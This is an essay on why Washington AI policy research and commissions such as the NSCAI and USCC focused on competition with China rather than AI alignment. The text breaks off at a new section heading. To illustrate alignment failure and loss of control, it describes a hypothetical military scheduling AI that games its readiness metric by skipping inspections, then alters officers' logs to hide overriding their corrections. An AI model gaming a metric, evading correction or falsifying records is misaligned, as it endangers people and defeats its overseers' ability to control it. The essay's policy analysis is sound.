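# Government demand and the China-competition focus of AI policy research in Washington

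## Who asks for AI policy research in Washington and who supplies it

AI policy research is the study of what governments should fund, buy, regulate or restrict in artificial intelligence, and what they should expect of other countries. In Washington, think tanks and university centers do much of this work, largely for the members and staff of congressional committees, commissions that Congress creates to study a single subject, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Government interest rose quickly around 2018, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Jason Matheny, a member of that commission and a former head of the intelligence community's research-funding agency, said in a 2019 Georgetown University announcement that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than the supply.

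Matheny was then opening the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown to supply more of it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided the founding grant of $55 million over five years. The foundation paid for much AI policy research out of concern about catastrophic risk. In its write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it filed the award under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and objected that national security policymakers were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which does nothing to prevent accidents. The university described CSET as the largest center in the country for AI and policy. Six months later, despite the foundation's concern about risk, much of CSET's research was about China.

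Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy and later its interim executive director, said in a 2019 interview that conversations with officials drove many of the center's topics (Wiblin and Harris, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). A lot of those conversations were about competition between the United States and China, she said, and the center had started much of its work on that subject. When Robert Wiblin brought up AI systems that could reason as generally as people do, she said the topic made interesting weekend reading but was outside CSET's work, because the center wanted to be useful for decisions coming up soon.

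The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The foundation's listed goals for CSET included assessing technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", so some work on China was planned from the start. One of CSET's first recommendations, which was unrelated to China, was that NIST, the federal standards agency, build a national test bed for AI products and write technical standards for their safety and reliability.

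### The research centers

Two of the four most important suppliers are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSET is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and employs policy analysts, data scientists and translators. CSET's *Who We Are* describes it as a trusted advisor to national security policymakers. CSIS is a nonprofit that has worked on foreign policy and national security since 1962. Its AI unit dates from 2023, and CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* lists the unit's subjects as national security, geopolitics, economic competitiveness and global governance.

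The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defense and foreign policy think tank. It published *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Open Philanthropy took its objection to the pursuit of superiority from that report, so the objection came from within the defense world. RAND, which is much older, began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces. It now operates four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which do research for a government sponsor under long-term contract.

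### Sponsors, mandates and audiences

Client demand in Washington includes anything government bodies ask of outside researchers, paid or unpaid, whether by contract, legal mandate, hearing invitation or informal request. It covers three kinds of relationship, which bind a research center to very different degrees.

A sponsor pays under contract and has a say in the subject before the work starts. This is RAND's main relation with government. RAND tells prospective clients that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics, and RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* put the federal share of its American contract and grant revenue at 92% in fiscal year 2025. A breakdown in RAND's *How We're Funded* gives total revenue of about $470 million. The Army, the Air Force, and the Pentagon's central office together with other national security agencies provided some $185 million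 of it, or 39%. (Health agencies provided $73 million, a reminder that RAND is far from being only a defense house.)

The Pentagon contracted with RAND's National Defense Research Institute for up to $417 million of policy research, to be completed by the end of 2025. It named the fields in advance: acquisition and technology, forces and resources, cyber and intelligence, international security, and naval forces. It committed no money on signing, GovCon Wire reported. Under contracts of this type, the sponsor places orders up to a spending ceiling, so a study needs an official willing to order it. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense intelligence agencies among the institute's sponsors.

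That arrangement doesn't favor China over alignment as a subject, since a sponsor could order research on either. But contracts make it hard to study something that no sponsor wants, and RAND raises gifts partly to reach questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Contributions rose from $33 million to $97 million in a year, and the donors include a charitable fund acting on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. In late 2025, Toner said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that she was glad to see RAND researching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The contribution totals alone don't show that gifts paid for that research.

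A body with a legal mandate can call for work without paying for it. A congressional committee can invite a witness and issue a subpoena if the witness declines, and Congress can require a study by law. In 2019, Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up to consider the risks of engagement with China. The commission sent her questions beforehand. She told Wiblin and Harris that the questions were so close to CSET's existing projects that she borrowed from colleagues' draft reports to answer them. The research was therefore already in draft when the official questions arrived, though CSET had chosen its topics after listening to much the same circle of people.

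None of the four centers depends mainly on mandates. Congress once had an institution for mandated research, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years at the request of committee leaders. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* recounts that lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled much of the space since Congress closed the office in the 1990s. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, told the outlet that staff often arrive knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Such vague demand gives research suppliers considerable room to choose the question.

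Government officials are mainly an audience for CSET's research. They generally don't fund or direct it, but CSET may judge its success by whether they pay attention. When Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2021, CSET announced that the money freed researchers from short-term deliverables and that experts shaped the agenda. The supporters it thanked were foundations, a university network and Georgetown. As signs of success, it listed citations by the White House, the NSCAI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and former staff then working at the National Security Council and in Congress. The 2025 donor list in CSET's annual report (2026) also contains no government agency, although the National Science Foundation supported one of its workshops. Officials therefore had little funding to withdraw if CSET studied an unwelcome topic, though they could stop reading its work.

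Government both funds CNAS and CSIS and is an audience for their work. In the year to September 2023, CNAS's top bracket of published donors, those giving $500,000 or more, included Open Philanthropy, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and an Air Force office. CSET was a donor one bracket lower. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) counted $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors to CNAS in 2024, the second-highest sum among think tanks that disclose donors. The ranking is incomplete because about 40% of think tanks disclose none, and the institute itself takes a side in the debate over military spending and war. For CSIS, The Intercept (2021) cited a count of more than $5 million from government and defense contractors between 2014 and 2019, and CSIS's *Our Donors* still has a category for American and allied governments.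 CSIS's AI unit reaches officials mostly as an audience, through testimony, private briefings and reports.

These sums are weaker evidence than they look, because a contractor's gift doesn't show that a government official wanted the research, and CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control of its work. To tell whether money moved research away from alignment, we would need to know what question a given project was meant to answer and who wanted it answered.

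### Two questions about one system

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Suppose an air force uses an AI system to schedule maintenance, and the developers train it to raise the share of aircraft on the "ready to fly" list. Inspections take aircraft off the list, so the system may learn to postpone them. Its score then rises while the fleet gets more dangerous, because the developers wanted safe aircraft but rewarded a number that only usually goes with safety.

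Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In the same example, officers notice the missing inspections and restore the old schedule. The system uses its access to the scheduling software and the officers' logs to reverse the change and hide that it did so. This is an alignment failure, and it becomes a loss of control once the air force can no longer switch the system off and go back to paper.

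Competitiveness analysis compares countries' AI talent, chips, investment, publications and military adoption, usually those of the United States with those of China. An analyst of this kind would ask whether the Chinese air force has a similar scheduler, how many engineers each country can assign to the next version, and whose chips the scheduler runs on. CSET's early project on AI expertise covered how the United States and China were doing and how American immigration rules might change the comparison. Toner later told 80,000 Hours that the center's first studies were about the inputs to AI progress, namely talent, data and semiconductors.

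Knowing whether the United States or China leads in AI does not settle whether the systems are safe, or the reverse. The United States could field the better scheduler two years before China and still have a fleet full of uninspected aircraft. The two questions are related, though. Open Philanthropy worried that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make accidents more likely, in which case the competition would itself cause safety problems. Facts about chips can also help answer both questions, since the same supply chain affects who leads and who can build the most dangerous systems at all. A study's subject matter is therefore a poor guide to whether it is research on competition or on safety, which depends on what the study was meant to find out.

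The NIST test bed that CSET recommended in 2019 falls between the two. It is a tool for assurance, the testing and documentation that give users reason to trust that a system will work as specified. Assurance would catch the bad scheduler if the specification mentioned inspections. It helps less when developers have specified the wrong thing, which is much of the difficulty of alignment.

### The claim about demand and staffing

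One explanation of the CSET puzzle is that demand from officials and the choice of staff both pulled AI policy research away from alignment. Either claim could be true without the other.

The claim about demand is that officials asked mainly how the United States compared with China, and that the centers studied this question and gave alignment less attention as a result. A record of official questions that left out alignment, followed by research that also left it out, would give the claim some support. It would be better supported if a center had dropped an alignment project because no official wanted it, or had changed its agenda soon after a request. Official requests about safety that the centers answered with work on China would count against the claim, as would research on alignment or loss of control that nobody in government had asked for. Some of this unrequested work already exists.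 In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research, a subject it called largely absent from policy conversations.

A match between officials' questions and published studies would not show that the questions led to the studies, because something else may explain both. Toner told ChinaTalk that American national security policy was already organized around competition with China and that AI was one small part of it. She also said that the gap between AI systems that can be tested and hypothetical future AGI had narrowed only in the previous two years, which made the subject suitable for CSET's evidence-based methods. If she is right about that, a policy center in 2019 might have done little on alignment even with an eager audience.

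According to the staffing claim, people from China studies, intelligence and defense brought their own questions with them and would have kept asking them even if officials had asked for something else. Research centers did hire such people. CSET's founding lead analyst, William Hannas, had been the primary China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and CSIS hired the first director of its AI unit from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But a center that expects questions about China will hire people who can answer them, so their backgrounds alone don't show whether staffing or demand shaped the research. More useful evidence would come from cases in which only one of them changed, such as a new hire from AI safety whose arrival altered the output while officials kept asking the same questions, or a staff of China specialists that took up alignment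 when asked to.

Toner's career fits the claim badly. She worked at Open Philanthropy before she went to Beijing to study Chinese AI, and she describes herself as coming from the AI safety community, yet she helped set the strategy of a center whose work began with China. Her remark in 2025 that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", that is, not persuaded that AGI is close and should govern priorities, fits the claim better. The several reports on AGI that CSET's specialists on Chinese technology published that year also fit it, though more awkwardly. In them, the specialists described how China was pursuing AGI and presented that pursuit as a possible threat to American leadership in AI.

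## What Congress told the National Security Commission on AI to study

Congress created the NSCAI through section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets military policy and authorizes military spending. President Trump signed it on August 13, 2018. Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, was the key lawmaker behind the commission, according to the American Institute of Physics. The official record of the law, U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), lists House reports only from the Armed Services Committee and from the conference that settled the final text with the Senate. Because the commission began in a bill about the armed forces, it was likely to treat AI as a military matter even before its topics were chosen.

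Congress set up the commission as an independent body within the executive branch to review advances in AI, machine learning and "associated technologies", according to the opening clause reproduced in U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The act provided $10 million for it in the first year, as Edwards reported in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (2018).

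### The nine subjects

Congress told the commission to recommend ways to advance AI development to meet the country's security and defense needs, but did not ask it to consider whether to advance AI at all. Congress also listed subjects to examine, which the commissioners summarized as nine items in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*.

Congress listed national competitiveness first, followed by the means of sustaining technological advantage, a phrase that implies the United States has an advantage and should keep it. Next came trends in international cooperation and competitiveness, which involve other countries as possible partners as well as rivals. Two items concern what a country needs to make progress in AI: investment in basic and advanced research, and workforce and training.

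Risk is the sixth item, described as the potential risks of military use. According to the slightly fuller wording in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the commission was to consider the risks of AI in military applications and what such uses would mean for international law. The next item, ethics, also concerned future applications in national security and defense. The last two items were data standards, with incentives for defense-related industries to share training data, and the future evolution of AI.

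Five of the nine subjects are about national strength or what produces it, and two are about harm. These proportions are better evidence of Congress's priorities than the order of the list, since lawmakers don't always put the most important thing first.

The wording of the risk item matters more for alignment than its position on the list. "Military use" defines risks by who is using the system, not by what goes wrong with it. The item would cover an air force maintenance scheduler that learns to postpone inspections, but not the same failure in a system that a commercial laboratory built for civilian customers. Congress didn't require the commission to study loss of control. The commission could still have done so, including in commercial systems, under the future evolution of AI, which is the broadest item on the list and the natural place for questions about much more capable systems.

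The commissioners' summary of the list does not mention China or any other country. But Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the commission came about as officials grew more worried that competitors like China would overtake the United States in AI. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a commentary published two weeks after the act was signed, identified three concerns behind it: partnerships between government and business, ethics, and competition with China.

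### Who chose the commissioners

Officials responsible for defense and intelligence chose ten of the 15 commissioners. The Pentagon appointed two, and the chair and senior minority member of each House and Senate armed services and intelligence committee appointed one apiece. The Commerce Department and the leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees appointed the other five. The House science committee, which oversees NIST and much civilian research, appointed no one.

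| Who appointed | Seats | Commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 2 | William Mark, Andrew Moore |
| House Armed Services | 2 | Eric Schmidt, Eric Horvitz |
| Senate Armed Services | 2 | Katharina McFarland, Robert Work |
| House Intelligence | 2 | Safra Catz, Steve Chien |
| Senate Intelligence | 2 | Jason Matheny, Chris Darby |
| Commerce Department | 1 | Gilman Louie |
| House Energy and Commerce | 2 | Andy Jassy, Mignon Clyburn |
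| Senate Commerce | 2 | José-Marie Griffiths, Ken Ford |

It would be a mistake to read the commissioners' careers off this table. Leaders of the House Intelligence Committee picked Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Chien, who led an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Pentagon's own choices were a computer scientist from the research institute SRI and the new head of AI at Google's cloud business. Meanwhile the Commerce Department chose Louie, the founder of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA. Darby ran the same fund. (Senator Mark Warner had first given Darby's seat to a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve.)

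Defense and intelligence officials appointed ten of the commissioners. Four of the ten had built their reputations in the Pentagon or around the intelligence agencies: Work, a former deputy defense secretary; McFarland, a former Pentagon acquisition chief; Darby; and Matheny, who was about to open CSET. Another four came from technology companies: Moore of Google, Horvitz of Microsoft, Catz of Oracle, and Schmidt, who had run Google and became the commission's chair. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee separately appointed Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business.

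This complicates the idea that security officials simply chose people like themselves, and it suggests that commercial interest also influenced the report. Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract when their executives joined the commission. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the commission's report later recommended, among other things, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The overlap doesn't show that anyone voted to benefit a company. But people who sell computing have a reason to favor more government computing whether or not China is ahead, and neither the demand claim nor the staffing claim accounts for that.

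### From the mandate to the final report

The commission issued interim reports and quarterly recommendations from 2019 on, and Congress put some of its recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out. Congress had given the commission a broad instruction to examine competitiveness, but a year before the final report, the commissioners were already describing their purpose as accelerating American efforts to "win the AI competition", in the letter that opens NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). They made proposals in six areas: research money, faster use of AI in the Pentagon, the workforce, hardware and 5G, cooperation with allies, and ethical and responsible AI.

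The final report appeared on March 1, 2021. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021) lists the report's two parts as "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". A January draft from NSCAI divides the 16 chapters evenly between them. Matching the draft's chapter titles to the subjects in section 1051 is approximate, but it shows which of Congress's questions gained prominence and which lost it.

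| Subject in section 1051 | Closest chapters |
|---|---|
| National competitiveness | 9, A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation |
| Technological advantage | 12, Intellectual Property; 13, Microelectronics; 14, Technology Protection |
| International cooperation and competitiveness | 9 again; 15, A Favorable International Technology Order |
| Investment in research | 11, Accelerating AI Innovation |
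| Workforce and training | 6, Technical Talent in Government; 10, The Talent Competition |
| Risks of military use | 4, Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare |
| Ethical concerns | 7, Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems; 8, Upholding Democratic Values |
| Data standards and sharing | None by title |
| Future evolution of AI | None by title |

The commission devoted three chapters to technological advantage and none specifically to the future evolution of AI, the subject under which it could most easily have studied loss of control. Chapter titles are only a rough guide, though, because a subject without its own chapter may still come up in several.

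Only chapter 7 is about whether AI systems work as people intend, but a broader definition of safety could also include chapter 4, which covers the dangers of autonomous weapons, and chapter 8, on privacy and civil rights. All three are in the part on defense, not the part on the technology competition. Chapter 7 took up about four pages of the draft, compared with roughly nine for technology protection. The page count somewhat understates the work on safety, because the commission had also written a separate framework for responsible development and attached it as an appendix.

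In passages that Michael Klare quoted in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the commissioners called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and warned that it could overtake the United States within a decade. They wrote that the government had to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it."

Much of what the commissioners proposed would have added to American capacity without directly affecting China. They described $40 billion for AI research as a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They also proposed a digital service academy to train civilian technologists for government, a reserve corps of part-time specialists, and a second National Defense Education Act, modeled on the one Congress passed after the Soviet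 Union launched Sputnik. Other proposals were aimed at China itself, such as tighter export controls on semiconductor technology and stricter visa checks on researchers from institutions linked to the Chinese military.

Competition decided the commission's position on one safety question, whether to ban autonomous weapons. Several dozen countries and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted an international ban. By Klare's account, the commissioners rejected a ban because they did not trust China and Russia to comply, and called instead for the United States to develop such weapons while keeping some human control over them.

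### What "justified confidence" covers

The commission came closest to discussing AI alignment in Chapter 7. The phrase "justified confidence" in the chapter's title comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a system. Under that standard, the more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger those grounds need to be. The commissioners applied this idea to officials deciding whether to field a system, and asked how much confidence in it is enough.

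NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners' summary of the chapter, begins by arguing that if AI systems often fail, or behave unpredictably in ways that do serious damage, then leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. All four consequences are forms of non-adoption, and the damage appears as the reason for them. The summary later speaks of preventing "inadvertent disasters", so the commissioners also had the harm itself in mind, but they first present safety as a way to get AI into use.

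This kind of argument has an advantage in Washington because it gives officials who care only about keeping up with China a reason to pay for testing. It is weaker when a system works well enough to be adopted but is still dangerous. The maintenance scheduler would appear to work well for months. Its users would see more aircraft on the ready list and ask for more of the same software.

The recommendations go well beyond the opening argument. The commissioners wrote that current systems, such as image classifiers, are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to know in advance. They added in a note that there was less scientific knowledge about why, when and how AI systems fail. They wanted the government to put more of its research money into security and robustness, meaning reliable performance under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. They also wanted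 more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, so that users could tell whether it was working as intended.

The commissioners concluded that the methods used to test older military systems were not good enough for AI, which would need "an entirely new type" of testing. They recommended that the Pentagon test systems continuously and that NIST supply and regularly update standards, performance measures and tools. CSET had made a similar request in 2019, proposing a national test bed at NIST. Operators trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, so the commissioners also called for research on when humans and machines should hand control to each other. At the time only the Pentagon had a dedicated official for responsible AI, and the commissioners wanted one in every agency critical to national security and in each of the armed services.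 They also asked for audits, a review process for the riskiest systems, and policies that would let employees raise concerns about irresponsible development.

Much of this overlaps with alignment. Interpretability research may help reveal that a system has learned the wrong objective, regardless of why it is funded. The commissioners also asked agencies to monitor systems while they run, which could expose failures that testing missed. They also wrote of systems performing "as intended", which is broader than performing as specified. On a generous reading of that phrase, the scheduler fails the standard, because nobody intended it to skip inspections.

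The summary omits systems that are good at pursuing the wrong goal. The failures it covers are false alarms, missed detections, bias, outside attacks and breakdowns under unfamiliar conditions, all of which are failures of competence or security. The scheduler fits neither category, because it is competent and nobody has attacked it.

The gap is widest in the advice on monitoring. The commissioners recommended designs in which AI components check their own inputs and outputs while the wider system watches for anomalies. They recognized that monitoring could itself create weaknesses, and warned that it must be guarded against "external espionage or tampering". But if the scheduler altered the officers' logs to keep its score high, the tampering would come from inside the system, from the very component that is supposed to check itself. Engineers who followed the advice would probably still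 be better placed to notice than engineers who had no monitoring, but they would have designed their defenses to stop an intruder.

Chapter 7 is therefore mostly about assurance. That was a defensible choice in 2021, when the Pentagon was largely fielding the brittle classifiers that the commissioners described. Some people in the field already had broader worries. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 the year before, and researchers alarmed by the pace of the company's progress had left to found Anthropic.

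### The criticisms and the commission's defense

Klare objected to the report's whole direction. He saw a repeat of the Cold War, with China replacing the Soviet Union, AI replacing bombers and missiles, and the same warnings of a dangerous gap. He argued that if Congress adopted the proposals, universities would become outposts of the Pentagon, medicine and climate research would lose funding, and a new, open-ended arms race would begin. He asked lawmakers to check first whether AI would really decide future wars.

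Some of his forecasts went further than the proposals he described. He predicted that scholars with even the slightest connection to China would be forced out of academia, but by his own account the commissioners opposed cutting all scientific ties and aimed the visa checks at institutions connected to the Chinese military. His worry that the checks would lead to discrimination in practice is more plausible. He also acknowledged that the report was not only about rivalry, since the commissioners wanted industry standards against biased algorithms and limits on machines' power over life and death.

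Klare's list of neglected dangers included biased facial recognition, police use of AI and autonomous weapons, but not alignment. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-computer interaction who studies AI in warfare, also challenged the report, identifying six premises it had not examined. Hendrix interviewed her in *AI and National Security* about the essay and what he called the supposed arms race with China. Less attention to China would have left more room for other subjects, but critics of the race already had their own subjects in mind.

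Kelsey Piper, who was concerned about the risks of advanced AI, argued in Vox in April 2021 that the report's limits followed from the commission's mandate. She also conceded that the national security community had taken strange-sounding AI risks more seriously than the rest of the government had. So a commission drawn from another part of government might well have done less.

Her argument about the mandate fits much of the evidence. Congress asked mostly about strength, and the report is mostly about strength. Congress also asked about risk in military use, and the report's chapters on risk are in the half about defense. But the commissioners did not keep closely to the list of nine subjects. They wrote a chapter on reliability and testing, which are not on the list, and put China at the center, though the preface's account of the mandate does not name it. They gave no chapter to the future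 evolution of AI, which was on the list. The mandate explains the report's direction better than its omissions, because the commissioners could have covered some of the missing subjects without permission.

The commission seems to have understood its instructions more narrowly than Congress had written them. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari described the mission from Congress as maintaining the United States' advantage in AI, which was one of the nine items Congress had listed. Bajraktari ran the commission's staff, which included civilian and military personnel on loan from government agencies, and later led its private successor. He wrote that the commission had met anyone working on AI who would make time for it, and had taken seriously the concerns it heard that the technology could create new problems. He added that nearly all of its partners agreed that AI was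 enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use.

In the report's preface, the commissioners defended their approach on grounds of speed and openness. They said they had given advice continuously because the technology and foreign competitors would keep advancing before a final report was ready. They had also held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages in response to information requests, and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. This is a fair answer to anyone who suspects that a few executives and generals wrote the report in secret, but it doesn't address Piper's complaint about the scope of the inquiry.

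The commission invited written comments in May 2020, and people who worked on alignment responded. That September, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a Berkeley group founded to work on alignment, jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). All three organizations were concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The commission received their comment five months before its final report, so the commissioners had at least heard from the field when they settled on justified confidence as their main answer to the problem of unsafe AI.

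## What congressional committees and the US-China commission ask researchers

The NSCAI had its own staff and two and a half years to examine nine subjects. Congress usually asks for much less. When a committee invites a researcher to a hearing, the researcher has a few weeks to write testimony and about five minutes to summarize it, followed by perhaps two hours of questions.

### How a hearing narrows the subject

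House and Senate rules limit each committee to certain subjects, so members who want a hearing on AI have to focus on a part of it that their committee covers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which covers computer chips, held a hearing on the semiconductor industry on April 15, 2026. One of the four witnesses was a CSIS adviser, and the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026) reported that competition with China made the discussion urgent.

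Committee staff then title the hearing, pick witnesses and often send them topics or questions. The witnesses submit written testimony for the public record, and after the hearing members can send further questions for written answers. Staff can unintentionally exclude a subject at any of these steps. For example, a paper on alignment may be left out, without anyone rejecting it, because it doesn't address what the letter of invitation asked for.

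The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) works in much the same way, though its 12 members are not legislators but are appointed by congressional leaders. Congress created it in 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to report on how trade with China affects national security. Michael Kuiken, a member, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then writes an annual report of about 800 pages. His colleague Leland Miller added that most people in Washington work on today's issues, while the commission tries to look ahead. Loss of control over AI would seem to fit that outlook, if someone could connect it to China.

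### Toner's testimony in 2019

The commission's hearing of June 7, 2019 had panels on AI, new materials and new energy. Its title included "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of tying commercial production and research to military programs. In the transcript, USCC's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), co-chair Robin Cleveland asked the AI witnesses to assess China's capabilities, ambitions and limitations in AI, including its market, talent and policies on national champions and technical standards. She also asked them to weigh commercial interests and open science against national security in the American response.

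The commissioners already had views before anyone testified. Thea Lee, the other co-chair, said in her opening statement that the Chinese government's efforts to gain a decisive advantage were a significant threat. Cleveland's instructions did not cover whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

Two of the three witnesses on AI nevertheless had ties to organizations that worried about AI risk. Jeffrey Ding led work on China at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Toner had been a research affiliate of the same center while she lived in Beijing. The third witness, Elsa Kania, held positions at both CNAS and CSET, and her testimony was CNAS's *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ding and Toner could presumably have spoken at length about AI risk, but the commissioners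 wanted them for their knowledge of China.

Toner drew on existing CSET drafts to answer the written questions, so the invitation can't explain why CSET did that research. At most, it affected which of the center's work found an audience. A new center that sees one line of research welcomed in a Senate hearing room has some reason to do more of it, but one hearing isn't enough to show that CSET did so.

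She told Wiblin and Harris a few weeks later that her main message to the commissioners was that AI is too general a technology to contain like a rocket or an aircraft. Researchers share almost all their advances freely online, and companies give away the software tools that others use to build AI systems. If the commissioners thought of AI as a "widget" to lock up inside American borders, she said, their recommendations would be mistaken. She suggested testing any sentence about AI by replacing the term with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense. She accepted that controls on particular pieces of military software could work and that some already existed.

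Several commissioners asked about AI's role in the repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. According to Air Force Times (2019), Toner replied that the repression was caused by the Chinese government's willingness to carry it out, not by AI, and that any American response should condemn or sanction the repression itself, of which technology was a small part.

The commission had chosen the topic, and Toner had more freedom over some parts of her answer than others. CSET's summary of the testimony listed her recommendations as immigration reform and standard setting, both meant to improve American competitiveness in AI. Standard setting was the most likely way to bring up safety, since CSET wanted NIST to write standards for safe and reliable AI. Toner disagreed with the commissioners about how to stay ahead, but neither she nor CSET later reported any discussion of whether staying ahead was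 the right thing to ask about.

### The recommendation of a race to AGI

In November 2024, the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, the kind of AI that most worries people concerned about loss of control. This was the first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved.

The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also proposed that the defense secretary give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders, so that manufacturers would have to fill the project's orders first. They set no conditions about testing an AGI, keeping control of it or deciding when a system was too dangerous to build.

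They did not mention AI safety in the other 31 recommendations either. They did ask for an investigation into whether safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China could be trusted, and one of their six hearings that year was about the safety of Chinese consumer goods. So they considered product safety part of their job when the products were Chinese.

The idea of a program to reach AGI first seems to have come from officials rather than researchers. The commission heard 59 witnesses in 2024, including one from CSET who testified on Chinese AI investment, the institutions behind it and China's AI rules. But Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the AGI program himself, arguing that the United States should expect to be surprised by how advanced China was.

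The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the recommendation on the day it came out. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the full 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending an American race. China's 2017 national AI plan did aim for world leadership by 2030, but he read its targets as ordinary industrial policy. He compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

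Lovely also found technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. More seriously, the commissioners defined AGI first as AI that is as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain, and then as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different goals, perhaps years apart, and Congress could not tell from the text which one it was being asked to fund.

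The lack of evidence is the more damaging of his criticisms, though it doesn't prove that Helberg was wrong. The commissioners received classified briefings and can put material in a classified annex. Specialists on China still disagree about the facts. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services rather than achieve AGI, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. CSET's specialists described a more serious Chinese pursuit of AGI in their 2025 reports.

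Axios asked Kuiken how the commissioners had taken into account the concern that people could lose control of AGI. He answered that most people would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. This answers a different question, which government should own an AGI, and ownership matters much less if nobody can control the system. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation.

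Kuiken said he chose the comparison because the Manhattan Project, like the Apollo program, contracted with industry to reach a fixed objective. But the Manhattan Project also produced a weapon in secret during a war. Giving an AGI program that name would lead Beijing to expect a hostile purpose, and might start the race that the commissioners believed was already under way.

In 2025 a single agency for export controls and sanctions replaced the proposal as the commission's first priority, and a recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies went into a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commissioners set a public goal for quantum technology, "Quantum First" by 2030.

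Schriver and Kuiken now lead the commission as chair and vice chair. The AI chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, covers China's attempt to control the technology from chips to finished models. One of its AI recommendations, as summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), looks a good deal like safety policy. The commissioners want independent security assessments, and approvals that expire, before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and change. These requirements are fairly demanding, but they depend on where a model was made, so a power station could use an American model that had learned the wrong goal without the assessment.

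### What the House committees on China ask now

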